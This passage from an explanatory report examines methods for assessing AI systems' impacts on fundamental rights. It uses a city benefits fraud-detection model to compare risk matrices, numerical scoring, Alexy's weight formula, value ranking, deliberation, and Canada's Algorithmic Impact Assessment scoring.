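The template has one table for the initial levels and the safeguards, and another for the levels that remain afterwards. Suppose the city decided to pay half of each flagged benefit immediately. Its ratings might change like this:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | High | High |
| Exposure | Low | Low |
| Gravity | Medium | Low |
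| Effort | Medium | Low |

Severity falls from medium to low, while likelihood stays the same because the same number of people still have to wait for part of their money. Separating the inputs helps the city see which one a safeguard changes. Better training data might reduce exposure by preventing mistaken flags, and a hotline for rent problems might make it easier to recover.

One of the Catalan cases shows how the process can change a design. A university platform would predict which students were likely to drop out and mark each one green, yellow or red. The original design included dashboards for tutors, teachers and students. During the assessment, the team limited the individual predictions to tutors. Teachers would see only combined results for their classes, to avoid stigmatising weak students, and students would not see their own colour, to spare them stress. These safeguards are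 simple and probably inexpensive, but they leave students unaware of a prediction about them, which may be a harm that needs its own rating.

Four levels may be too coarse to register a real improvement. If the city shortened the delay from three weeks to two, applicants' total waiting time would fall by a third, from 4,200 weeks a year to 2,800. Gravity might well remain medium, and the residual risk would then look unchanged. A small improvement can also move a harm near a boundary down a level. An assessor should therefore report the number of weeks as well as the level.

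The risk level after safeguards is also a prediction. The city has to guess whether half a benefit will cover the rent and whether staff will send the money on time. Mantelero and colleagues recommend monitoring the system in use and repeating the assessment if the technology or its setting changes. They also recommend considering the legal reasons for a restriction alongside its level of risk. For example, if the law obliges the city to check certain applications before payment, the risk from those checks may be acceptable to the extent that the law requires them.

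APDCAT released free software for this process on 7 October 2026. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), users describe the system, select the rights it may affect and enter four ratings for each. They then add safeguards, and the program recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. It runs on the user's own computer without remote connections, which may reassure a city that doesn't want to share details of its fraud checks. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan community of data protection officers, combines the same rating tables with a data protection impact assessment.

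The software combines ratings in the same way for every user, but it can't check whether they are right. APDCAT states that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If one user rates the late fee as medium and another rates it as high, the program accepts both ratings.

### Why adding and multiplying give different answers

Many organisations prefer numbers to words because numbers are easy to sort. Suppose the city rates each of HUDERIA's four variables from 1 to 4, where a higher score for reversibility means that the harm is harder to undo, and compares two impacts. The first is a family losing its home after a late payment, which is grave and very hard to undo but unlikely and limited to one household. The second is the ordinary delay, which is milder but affects many more people.

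| | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family loses its home | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Payments arrive late | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 24 |

The lost home ranks first, by 10 to 9, if the city adds the scores, but multiplying the same scores puts the late payments first, by 24 to 16.

In a sum, the two 4s for the lost home make up for the two 1s. In a product, each 1 leaves the result unchanged, while every score for the late payments at least doubles it. Multiplying also makes some steps on the scale count more than others. Raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, but raising one from 3 to 4 increases the product by only a third. In a sum, both changes add one point.

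Neither calculation is justified here, because the scores form an ordinal scale, which shows the order of the levels but not how far apart they are. Losing a home scores 4 for scale and a late payment scores 2, which means that losing a home is worse, but not that it is twice as bad. Any other set of rising numbers would record the same judgements, so the city could number its levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, or 1, 3, 4 and 5.

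| Numbers for the four levels | Sum: home | Sum: late payments | Product: home | Product: late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 24 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 12 | 9 | 25 | 24 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 108 |

The lost home ranks first when the top number is 5, even if the city multiplies the ratings, while the last set of numbers puts the late payments first even if the city adds them. An official who knew which result the city wanted could choose a defensible set of numbers that produced it.

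Changing a single rating can also change the result. The city gave late payments 3 for probability because the number of delays is a forecast, but it could have given them 4, since some delays are almost certain. Both sums would then be 10.

The probability of a lost home depends on whether the city considers one family or all of them. Suppose that one late payment in 1,000 causes a family to lose its home. A family with one late payment is unlikely to lose its home, so a probability score of 1 seems right. But with 1,400 late payments a year, the chance that at least one family loses its home is about 75%, if the cases are independent, so for the city as a whole the event is likely. If the city raised the probability score from 1 to 3, the lost home would have a sum of 12 and a product of 48, and would rank first on both.

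Multiplication makes sense in this version of the example because payments and probabilities are real quantities. Multiplying 1,400 late payments a year by a one in 1,000 chance of losing a home gives an expected 1.4 lost homes a year, and twice as many late payments would give twice as many lost homes. A city council would still have to decide whether 1.4 lost homes matter more than the other delays, but it can debate that much more easily than the difference between scores of 16 and 24.

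### Whether tables of words avoid the problem

Mantelero's method uses no addition or multiplication. In the APDCAT interview, he calls its levels "descriptive rather than mathematical" and says this is typical of work on fundamental rights. The method's tables are still risk matrices, which have long had critics in other fields.

A risk matrix usually has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says it can be used as a screening tool to help decide which issues need treatment first and which need no further attention for now. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, argues that matrices have serious drawbacks for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. It cites the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who criticised them for leading organisations to use their resources badly.

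This can happen even when the matrix contains only words. Suppose the city calls a probability "low" below 10% and "medium" from 10% to 50%, and calls a loss "medium" from 1,000 to 10,000 euros. One group of applicants has a 9% chance of losing 9,000 euros each, and another has an 11% chance of losing 1,100 euros each. The expected loss is 810 euros per person in the first group and 121 euros in the second. But the first risk has low probability and medium severity, while the second is medium on both, so any sensible matrix will rate the second at least as high as the first. If the groups are the same size and the city has money to protect only one, using the matrix may lead it to choose the group with less than a sixth of the other's expected loss.

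Rights rarely come with such figures, so an assessor often can't make this comparison. That is a reason to be modest about the result, but it doesn't make the matrix more accurate. A matrix of words is also a formula, written as a table. Whoever rates or colours its cells has to decide whether a very severe but unlikely harm ranks above one that is medium on both counts, just as someone using numbers has to decide how to combine them. On a scale from 1 to 4, if the first harm scores 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood and the second scores 2 for each, adding puts the first harm ahead by 5 to 4, while multiplying gives a tie at 4.

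The lost home has low probability and exposure, so its likelihood is low. Its gravity and the effort needed to overcome it are very high, so its severity is very high. Its final rating therefore depends on one cell in the final table, the one that combines low likelihood with very high severity. If that cell is medium, the lost home could rank level with ordinary delays. If it is high, the lost home will probably rank first.

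Rating impacts in words prevents some kinds of false precision. By contrast, *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives each right a numerical score, and tests it on a system called LoanLens. In the accompanying table from the law journal MediaLaws (2025), the severity of an impact is the average of its intensity and the effort needed to remedy it. Human dignity has an intensity of 10 and an effort of 2, which gives a severity of 6. The rights of older people have a severity of 4.5, and the right to liberty has a severity of 4.

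An assessor probably could not distinguish 4.5 from 4. The average also hides the effect on dignity's intensity of 10, because an impact with 6 for both intensity and effort would get the same result. The description "very high gravity, low effort" conveys more, and readers are less likely to calculate with it. Mantelero and colleagues also reject any total across different rights, arguing that a small impact on one right cannot compensate for a large impact on another.

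Tables of words avoid false precision in how assessors present their results, but not in how they rank impacts. They can also discard much information. Four inputs with four levels each can combine in 256 ways, which the final table reduces to four levels. The Catalan template limits this loss by recording the four original ratings in a separate table. But a manager who reads only the tables on safeguards will see likelihood, severity and overall impact, not whether a high likelihood came from probability or from exposure.

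Verbal ratings can also mislead. In another article on a four-by-four matrix, Techniques de l'Ingénieur observes that terms such as "strong likelihood" mean different things to different people unless someone defines them precisely. The Catalan definition of medium probability, that harm "may occur", could describe a chance of 5% or 50%. Readers would be more likely to question a number such as 2.5 than the word "medium", which sounds reasonable.

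The city could make better use of a matrix by taking a few precautions:

- It could define the levels in its own terms before rating anything. "Low" exposure might mean fewer than 5% of applications.
- It could keep real quantities, such as 1,400 payments and three weeks, next to the levels.
- It could repeat the calculation with other defensible ratings. If the order changes, the city should treat the impacts as roughly equal or discuss them in more detail.
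- It could adopt a rule that any impact with very high severity needs a safeguard, however unlikely it is.

Such a rule would protect the family that might lose its home without anyone having to compare a score of 16 with one of 24. But a determined assessor can connect almost any system with a death or an eviction, so the city would need to ask for a credible account of how the model could lead to the harm. Otherwise it would spend its whole budget on remote possibilities. The matrix would still be useful for a first sort of the list.

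### Whether different assessors agree

Ratings are of little use for comparing systems if they depend mainly on who assigns them. Two cities that use the same benefits model should rate its impacts similarly unless their residents or procedures differ. There is little evidence on whether ratings are this consistent, and it is not very reassuring.

The most direct figures on agreement between raters come from the Farsight experiment, where kappa was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Two assessors who used each of four levels equally often would give the same rating 25% of the time by chance, about 32% of the time with a kappa of 0.09, and about 36% of the time with a kappa of 0.14.

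The raters worked through long lists of harms for several applications. A team that had studied one system closely and defined its rating levels might agree much more. But harm to a right is probably harder to rate than a concrete event. Most people know roughly how bad a late rent payment is, but fewer could say whether the same delay does "significant" or "serious" harm to the right to social security.

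The Catalan cases don't settle the matter, because the participants discussed them to improve a shared assessment. Discussion can correct mistakes, as when a lawyer points out a relevant court ruling, but it can also produce agreement because junior staff defer to a senior colleague. To tell correction from deference, researchers would need several teams to rate the same system without seeing each other's work.

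In his interview with APDCAT, Mantelero says that the result will always depend on the expert's skill, and that very few people currently have the necessary expertise. In his note for the Commission, he cautions that ethics reviewers may assess very similar research projects differently, including how serious the issues are. In his 2024 article, he also asks for the level of agreement between experts.

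Using four levels may itself affect agreement. Without a middle level, two assessors who both think a harm lies between medium and high have to pick one, and may pick differently. Their ratings would then exaggerate a small disagreement. With five levels, both might choose the middle one, and their agreement would show little more than shared uncertainty. A measure that counts only exact matches would give the five-level ratings a higher score, so it is better to also measure how far apart the ratings are.

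The city could run a small, inexpensive test of its own. Before any discussion, a caseworker, a lawyer and someone from a debt-advice charity could each rate the late payments and write down their reasons. Suppose they rate gravity as low, medium and very high. Using only the middle rating would hide why they differ. The caseworker may be thinking of a typical applicant, who borrows from relatives, while the charity's adviser may be thinking of a client whose landlord began eviction proceedings after one missed payment. They may agree about how bad each case is. The city could then rate the two groups of applicants separately, and check whether a family is behind on rent before holding back its payment.

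## Deciding which value comes first when values conflict

The ratings help the city see how badly a late payment would hurt different families, but they don't show whether finding 900,000 euros of errors justifies that harm. The city could decide by giving every value a numerical weight and adding up the results. With the methods in this section, an assessor instead ranks values by giving reasons, and can combine several of the methods.

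### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

Some values are so important that no benefit can justify violating them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI systems, gives the examples of international law's prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture, which bind every state even in an emergency. If a system involved torture, an impact assessment would not need to consider how much money it saved.

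According to *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), the vast majority of rights are qualified rather than absolute, meaning that a public interest or another right can justify limiting them. Privacy and property, which the city's model affects, are both qualified.

There is also a limit to how far qualified rights can be restricted. Lewis and colleagues point out that under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter, any restriction must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right. If the city indefinitely stopped all payments to anyone the model flagged, it would probably violate the essence of the right to social assistance. A three-week delay seems to fall short of that for most applicants, though a family without money for food might disagree. In *The Construction of Constitutional Rights*, the legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2012) considers it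 highly unlikely that anyone could identify the core of a right without weighing it against other things, which would make this limit less fixed than it looks.

The AI Act's bans also result partly from weighing values against each other. The Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, so the city could not use one to check whether its caseworkers were paying attention. But the Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, which Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain as a judgement that these purposes justify even a very serious interference. They also argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which some impacts are unacceptable however unlikely they are.

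Absolute limits are quick to apply, and an organisation can't bargain them away. But the city's plan probably doesn't cross any of them, so they don't help the city choose between the 900,000 euros and the 1,400 late payments.

### Suitability and necessity

Courts usually handle conflicts between qualified rights and other aims with a three-part proportionality test. A measure must help to achieve its aim (suitability). There must be no milder measure that would achieve the aim equally well (necessity). The gain must justify the interference that remains (balancing). The first two parts are meant to rule out avoidable interference. If the city can spare applicants a delay without giving up anything it wants, it should do so.

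Judging whether an AI system is suitable requires evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for comparing the system with existing practice, and for particular care when a benefit depends on identifying a personal attribute. For example, the city's forecast is evidence that the model finds errors, but not that it identifies dishonest people.

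The size of the model's benefit can depend heavily on the existing practice it is compared with. If the city currently checked 2,000 applications at random, it would find about 60 errors worth 90,000 euros and delay 1,940 correct payments. The model would find 540 more errors and delay 540 fewer correct payments, so it would be better on both counts. But if experienced caseworkers already found 400 errors in 2,000 checks, the model would find only 200 more, worth 300,000 euros.

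To test necessity, the city could consider paying everyone on time, then checking the flagged applications and reclaiming any overpayments. If this could recover the full 900,000 euros at no extra cost, the delays would be unnecessary and the original plan would fail the test. If it could recover only 80%, the city would lose 180,000 euros, or about 129 euros for each of the 1,400 correct payments that would now arrive on time. The alternative would then be milder but less effective, so the necessity test wouldn't rule out the original plan. The city would have to move on to balancing and decide whether punctual payment is worth about 129 euros per applicant.

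### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets out a formula for this last step. It rests on a simple rule: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. "Principle" here includes constitutional rights as well as public aims such as health. The formula is:

W = (I1 × W1 × R1) / (I2 × W2 × R2)

| Term | Meaning | Possible values |
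|---|---|---|
| I1 | How seriously the measure interferes with the first principle | 1 (light), 2 (moderate), 4 (serious) |
| I2 | How seriously the second principle would suffer without the measure | 1, 2, 4 |
| W1, W2 | How important each principle is in the abstract, whatever the case | 1, 2, 4 |
| R1, R2 | How reliable the factual assumptions on each side are | 1 (reliable), 1/2 (plausible), 1/4 (not evidently false) |
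| W | The weight of the first principle in this particular case | Above 1, the first principle prevails; below 1, the second does; at 1, they tie |

The right to life has a higher abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes, but many principles have the same abstract weight. When two conflicting principles do, their abstract weights, W1 and W2, cancel out.

Alexy's main example is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with freedom of expression (4). It regarded "born murderer" as at most a moderate attack on the officer (2), because the magazine had given similar joke titles to several people. This gives 4/2 = 2, so freedom of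 expression prevailed. The court considered "cripple" a serious humiliation, which gives 4/4 = 1, and it upheld the damages for that word.

In the city's case, the first principle might be equal treatment and the second the careful use of public money. Suppose the assessors think that the model would interfere seriously with equality by delaying group A's correct payments more often, but that the evidence for this is only plausible. They regard the financial gain as moderate and certain. If both principles have the same abstract weight, the calculation is:

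W = (4 × 1 × 1/2) / (2 × 1 × 1) = 1

This is a tie. According to Alexy, a tie in constitutional law leaves room for discretion because balancing doesn't determine a result. In the city's case, balancing would neither rule the model out nor require it.

Better evidence could break the tie. If a trial confirmed the unequal delays, R1 would rise to 1 and equality would prevail with a weight of 2. If the suspicion turned out to have almost no support, R1 would fall to 1/4, equality would have a weight of 1/2, and the financial gain would prevail. This gives a city an awkward incentive not to test its model for unequal treatment, since avoiding tests can keep R1 low. Alexy's second rule helps here by requiring a more certain justification for a more serious interference with a right. The 900,000 euros are a forecast, so R2 should arguably be 1/2 as well, and equality would again prevail with a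 weight of 2.

The numbers assigned to the levels also affect the result, as they did when the city multiplied its severity ratings. If assessors compare only I1 and I2, any rising set of numbers puts the same value first. Once they include reliability, the size of the steps between the numbers can change which value comes first. With 1, 2 and 3 for the three levels, the city's result would be 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the financial gain would come first. With 1, 3 and 9, it would be 4.5/3 = 1.5, and equality would come first.

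Alexy chose doubling because he thinks a right should resist interference more and more strongly as the interference becomes graver. His example is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On a nine-level scale, subtracting ordinary scores gives freedom a lead of 9 − 1 = 8, while dividing scores that double at each level gives it a weight of 256. The example is a good argument for steps that grow, but it doesn't show that each level should count twice as much as the one below it rather than three times.

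### Whether the numbers add anything

Many critics think the formula merely restates a judgement in numbers. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges weigh them arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal scholar Thomas Riehm argues that the scale is opaque and the method violates principles of arithmetic. *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* (Červínek, 2020) argues that the basic rule is too simple, while the formula is too complicated and still fails to capture what makes conflicts between rights difficult. Others object that such a theory can explain any decision after the fact but can't guide future decisions.

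Alexy's own discussion of a German ruling on cannabis gives some support to this last objection. The court upheld the ban and called the legislature's assumptions about the drug's dangers "maintainable", which corresponds to 1/2 in his formula. Public health could therefore count for at most 4 × 1/2 = 2. Since the ban survived, Alexy infers that the interference with liberty can't have been more than moderate. He sees this as an advantage because the formula reveals a judgement the court left unstated, but a critic could reply that he derived the rating for liberty from the verdict.

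Alexy replies that the numbers stand for judgements that people can give reasons for. The claim that "cripple" is a serious insult, for instance, rests on the argument that the word expresses disrespect and humiliates a disabled person. Someone may dispute this, but if that made the claim irrational, most legal reasoning would be irrational too. He compares the formula to a logical proof, which connects premises to a conclusion without showing that the premises are true. Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, adds that criticism of balancing has practical force only if there is a convincing alternative.

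This answers the charge that balancing must be arbitrary, but it doesn't make the result reliable. Alexy relies on the constitution as a common point of view that lets judges compare an insult with a fine. Judges also have precedents and written arguments from both sides. Three people in a benefits office have much less to guide them, and their ratings may differ as widely as those in the previous section. Even for courts, *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes that the theory is representative of how the proportionality test works in Germany.

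The formula is still useful as a checklist because it makes assessors consider what would happen without the measure and how good the evidence is on each side. The city could write these judgements in words and leave out the multiplication.

The city also doesn't have to repeat the exercise for each of the 2,000 flagged applications. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining "definitional balancing", which uses proportionality to resolve conflicts between rights, with reasoning that allows for exceptions. The city might weigh the interests once and adopt a rule never to delay payment to a household with children. It could then make an exception if, for example, there was strong evidence that somebody had stolen the applicant's identity.

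### Scheler's higher and lower values

Value-based engineering ranks values differently. Max Scheler, the philosopher behind it, held that values have a natural order, and that people act ethically when they choose a higher value over a lower one. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* lists his criteria. A value is higher if it:

- lasts longer;
- satisfies people more deeply;
- does not have to be divided when people share it, unlike a loaf of bread;
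- depends less on the particular person or thing that has it;
- is good in itself and not merely useful for something else.

The telemedicine start-up faced a conflict between respect and efficiency. Doctors show respect for colleagues when they recommend them without bias, and a database of ranked specialists might replace these recommendations with a quicker search. Spiekermann and Winkler consider respect the higher value. They argue that it makes sense to ask what efficiency is good for, but nobody would ask that about respect. In value sensitive design, by contrast, designers try to balance conflicting values without placing one above another.

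For the city, Scheler's order would probably put respect for honest applicants above administrative efficiency. This is a useful correction, because efficiency is easy to measure and is often given priority by default. The order is less helpful with the 900,000 euros. Money ranks low because it is only a means, but the city could spend it on school meals or a shelter for homeless people. Assessors would then have to compare respect with those things, which are much harder to rank below respect.

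The criteria also don't account for urgency. Food ranks below respect under them because it has to be divided and satisfies people only briefly. But a parent with an empty fridge may prefer a humiliating interview that brings help today to a polite letter and a payment in three weeks.

People also disagree about the order of values. One resident may put fairness to taxpayers above compassion for applicants, and another may do the opposite. A follower of Scheler can say that one of them sees the values less clearly, but has no neutral way to show which one. The argument for ranking one value above another is most convincing when one is plainly a means to something else, as efficiency is, and much weaker when both are good in themselves.

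### How the telemedicine company ranked its values

The telemedicine company had to rank 14 core values, which the researchers had derived by grouping students' answers. Value-based engineering calls for three checks at this stage. The first considers how well each value fits the company's mission. Under the second, which comes from duty ethics, leaders should support only values they would want everyone to adopt, and should not treat people merely as a means to profit. The third compares the values with the law, human rights agreements and any principles the company has already adopted.

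The researchers laid out the 14 groups on a table and moved them around while discussing each one with the chief executive. The business check had left two candidates for first place, knowledge and equality, and each would have led to a different product.

| | Knowledge first | Equality first |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Doctors help each other with difficult diagnoses | Every patient reaches a good specialist, whatever their income or insurance |
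| Kind of service | A secure platform where doctors cooperate and learn | A lean help desk that refers patients quickly |
| Other priorities | Reliability, accuracy and privacy | Trust, then accuracy |
| Patient data | Doctors store and share a good deal | The company keeps as little as possible |
| Main worry | Protecting the shared health data | Excluded doctors lose trust, and patients use the service for quick sick notes |

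The researchers recommended putting knowledge first. They expected that doctors would support a platform that helped them, and that their cooperation would lead to referrals to specialists. The chief executive chose equality instead, because richer patients often have better access to specialists. This choice affected the design. For example, the company might hide a patient's insurance status from doctors so that it could not bias them. The company would also have to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, which software could not do.

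Doctors' associations later declined to cooperate, so the researchers' concern about the profession's support was justified. No one can know whether the associations would have backed the other product.

Scheler's hierarchy seems to have had little influence on the choice here. Knowledge and equality can both plausibly be called high values, and the argument for knowledge rested largely on what would win doctors' support. The case is better evidence that ranking values matters than that there is a reliable way to rank them. A company that treated all 14 values as equally important might have built a mixture of the two products that served neither purpose well.

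### Guided deliberation

In the Alan Turing Institute's workbook for British civil servants, Leslie and colleagues describe how a group can discuss a conflict between values, but they offer no ranking of their own. They start with two approaches that also underlie IEEE 7000's questions, judging an action by its consequences and judging it by principles. They think the right approach depends on the situation. Lying to a murderer to save someone hidden in the cellar seems right because of the consequences, while taking credit for a colleague's work seems wrong on principle, even if it leads to a promotion.

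In their main example, an invented council wants a model to choose sites for new housing. The model would speed up building but end the slow consultations in which residents and council staff get to know and trust each other. Someone who judges by consequences might accept this loss for the sake of more homes, while someone who regards social cohesion as a matter of principle might reject it however many homes the council could build.

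The workbook turns this into a 45-minute exercise:

1. Each small group takes a pair of conflicting values.
2. It considers the conflict from both approaches and writes a "balancing plan".
3. The whole team discusses the plans and lists the project's possible benefits.
4. Each person votes on whether to develop the system, and marks the notes that best explain the vote.

The last step is particularly useful, since a plain vote would record only the result. In the city, two caseworkers might vote against the model, one because of the delays and the other because it could harm group A. Better payment procedures might change the first caseworker's mind but not the second's.

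Sorting the arguments into consequences and principles helps people understand each other, but it doesn't settle the conflict, because it gives no rule for choosing between the two. The city could defend the model by its consequences (900,000 euros) or on principle (the public should not pay for errors). Opponents could point to 4,200 weeks of waiting, or to the principle that a public office pays what it owes on time.

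Much therefore depends on the quality of the discussion. Leslie and colleagues ask participants to be sincere, to consider everyone's interests equally, and to include anyone the decision affects. They recognise that real discussions often favour powerful people, and suggest giving less powerful participants training and resources. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Impact Assessment*, an online version of the same advice, says that reaching a consensus should always involve deliberation between team members and stakeholders. In the workbook's training exercise, however, the stakeholders are invented characters whom the participants have to keep in mind.

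In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried a more detailed method with health workers. They held a workshop on an app for people with a chronic lung disease. The app can recommend rest and breathing techniques, medication, or an immediate call to a health professional. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has the disease ranked the factors that should guide its advice. They then placed coloured chips on five-point scales to show which advice was acceptable at each level, such as mild or severe breathlessness.

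The group agreed that when factors conflict, the one that warrants the most cautious advice prevails. If severe breathlessness warrants seeing a doctor, the app should recommend it even if every other factor points to rest. The group also refused to let a shortage of staff influence the advice, because staffing should not limit a patient's care.

The workshop shows that a small group can turn vague values into rules a developer could use. But only three people took part, and the rule about staff shortages affects people outside the group, since other patients may wait longer if the app sends more people to the doctor. Similarly, the city's applicants could agree that the city should never delay a payment to save money, but residents who would lose a service as a result might not accept that.

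### Redesign that removes the conflict

Sometimes a different design makes it unnecessary to choose between values. *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering* (Spiekermann, 2023) gives the example of the body scanners introduced at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Early versions showed security staff an image of the passenger's naked body, so privacy and security seemed to conflict. One manufacturer, L3, then displayed a stick figure instead, which let staff look for weapons without seeing the passenger's body.

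Passengers still had to stand in the scanner with their legs apart and their hands up. Spiekermann thinks this posture made ordinary travellers feel like suspects and harmed their dignity. A European competitor designed a scanner that let them keep their hands down, and by 2021 many European airports seemed to be choosing it. Assessors who treated the problem as a choice between privacy and security would have missed the harm to dignity.

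However, the new designs didn't guarantee security. Spiekermann cites a 2015 news report that American airport security had failed to find fake weapons and explosives in 96% of covert tests. A redesign that protects privacy and dignity is of little use if the machine doesn't detect weapons and explosives.

The city could look for a similar solution. Paying on time and checking afterwards would spare honest applicants the delay but leave the 600 applicants with errors owing the city 1,500 euros each. The city would then have to weigh recovering public money against keeping poor families out of debt. Repayment in small instalments would reduce this problem. Faster checks before payment would also help, since a two-day delay would harm far fewer people than a three-week one, but the city would probably have to hire more caseworkers.

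If no acceptable design exists, the organisation may have to give up the project. Spiekermann describes a university that wanted an outside AI service to score applicants' motivation letters. The service had been trained on Twitter posts, and the project leader did not know how it calculated the scores. As far as Spiekermann knows, the university dropped the idea. Value-based engineering requires organisations to be willing to abandon a project, even one that would be profitable.

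### Who should set the priorities

Each of these methods leaves some room for judgement, so the result depends on who decides. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), written about the draft AI Act, argues that courts and legislatures should normally balance fundamental rights. A company that does so weighs other people's rights against its own profits. Companies also differ in how much risk they accept and how much they know about rights, so people with the same rights may get different protection. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers or deployers choose a method that makes their system look less risky and so avoid legal duties.

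But courts usually act after someone complains, and legislatures can't examine every model that a city buys. Ferrigno and colleagues observe that the law often fails to turn broad principles into precise instructions, which leaves developers and deployers to assess proportionality themselves. They add that companies, especially small ones, may not be prepared to do so.

Value-based engineering, much of which IEEE 7000 standardises, gives senior managers a large part in ranking the values. One reason is that engineers who don't know the priorities will argue about them later. The other is to hold leaders accountable. They have to endorse their choices publicly and under their own names, which makes it harder for them to blame the software or a junior employee.

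*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* says that executives should not impose the ranking of values by "brute force", and that the decision needs the "true consent" of the stakeholder representatives, who should "by and large" support the ranking process. The company should ask for feedback again after launch. The ranking must also stay within the law and human rights agreements.

It isn't clear how much consent this requires. "True consent" suggests that representatives could refuse, while "by and large" suggests that a few objections would not stop the project. The telemedicine case doesn't show how it would work, because the published account describes the ranking as a discussion between the researchers and the chief executive. It is hard to tell whether the patients' or doctors' view would have prevailed if they had preferred knowledge to equality.

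The city has one advantage over a company, which is that residents can vote out its council. It would make sense for the council, and not the benefits office or the software firm, to decide how much delay to accept for a given saving. But the council benefits from the savings, and applicants are probably a minority of voters. It should therefore publish its reasons together with the objections of applicants and caseworkers, and let someone outside the benefits office review both.

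Consent counts for less when people have no alternative. A patient who dislikes a telemedicine service can visit a doctor in person, but a family that needs benefits has to accept whatever procedure the city uses. Representatives can agree to a set of priorities on behalf of a group, but they can't give up an individual's rights.

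## Adding different values into one score

Deliberation is slow, and a government with many AI systems needs a way to decide which deserve the closest scrutiny. Some methods therefore combine the effects on several values into a single number. A total is easy to compare and act on, but a good result on one value can offset a bad result on another.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration, requires federal departments to score systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards, both at the start of the design phase and again before launch. It then publishes the final result.

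| Risk area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, vulnerable groups, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as social assistance | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
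| Data | Personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk questions.
2. Add up the points for safeguards, such as consultations, audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. The maximum is 77.
3. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, which means 62 points or more, deduct 15% from the risk score. Otherwise, deduct nothing.
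4. Express the result as a percentage of the maximum risk score, and find the level.

The level determines much of what the department must do next. The table shows some of the requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Government of Canada (2025) guidance on peer review confirms the number of experts for Levels II and III.

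| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must decide | The department's most senior official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must decide | The Treasury Board |

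A system with 95 risk points has 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it has 62 safeguard points, its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. With 61 safeguard points, it would have stayed at Level III. The deduction is the same whether the safeguards address the system's main danger or something else.

### What Canada's total can hide

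Five of the impact questions ask directly about values. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a document from a Canadian government collaboration site, gives their wording. Departments rate the effect on each of the following, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact":

- rights or freedoms;
- equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy;
- health and wellbeing;
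- economic interests;
- the sustainability of an ecosystem.

Other questions cover how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and which groups would suffer most. Another covers people the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and would apply to the honest applicants the city's model flags.

The 20 impact questions together are worth 31% of the maximum score, slightly less than the data questions. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points in the other areas would be at Level II, "moderate impact", and could make decisions without human involvement. It would need about 34 more points to reach Level III, some of which a real system would collect in the other areas.

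Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows the same pattern in a real assessment of an unemployment insurance model, made with an earlier version of the questionnaire. New information about a claim can require staff to recalculate the benefit, which creates about 300,000 tasks a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation will raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so the department can close the cases with a prediction of "unchanged" and concentrate on the rest.

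The system scored 30 points and was at Level I. The data questions added 18 of those points, including four because the system connects to other IT systems. The five value questions added one point each, since the department expected little or no impact on any of the values. If the highest rating was worth four points, a very high impact on people's rights would have raised the score by only three points, less than the four added for the connection to other IT systems.

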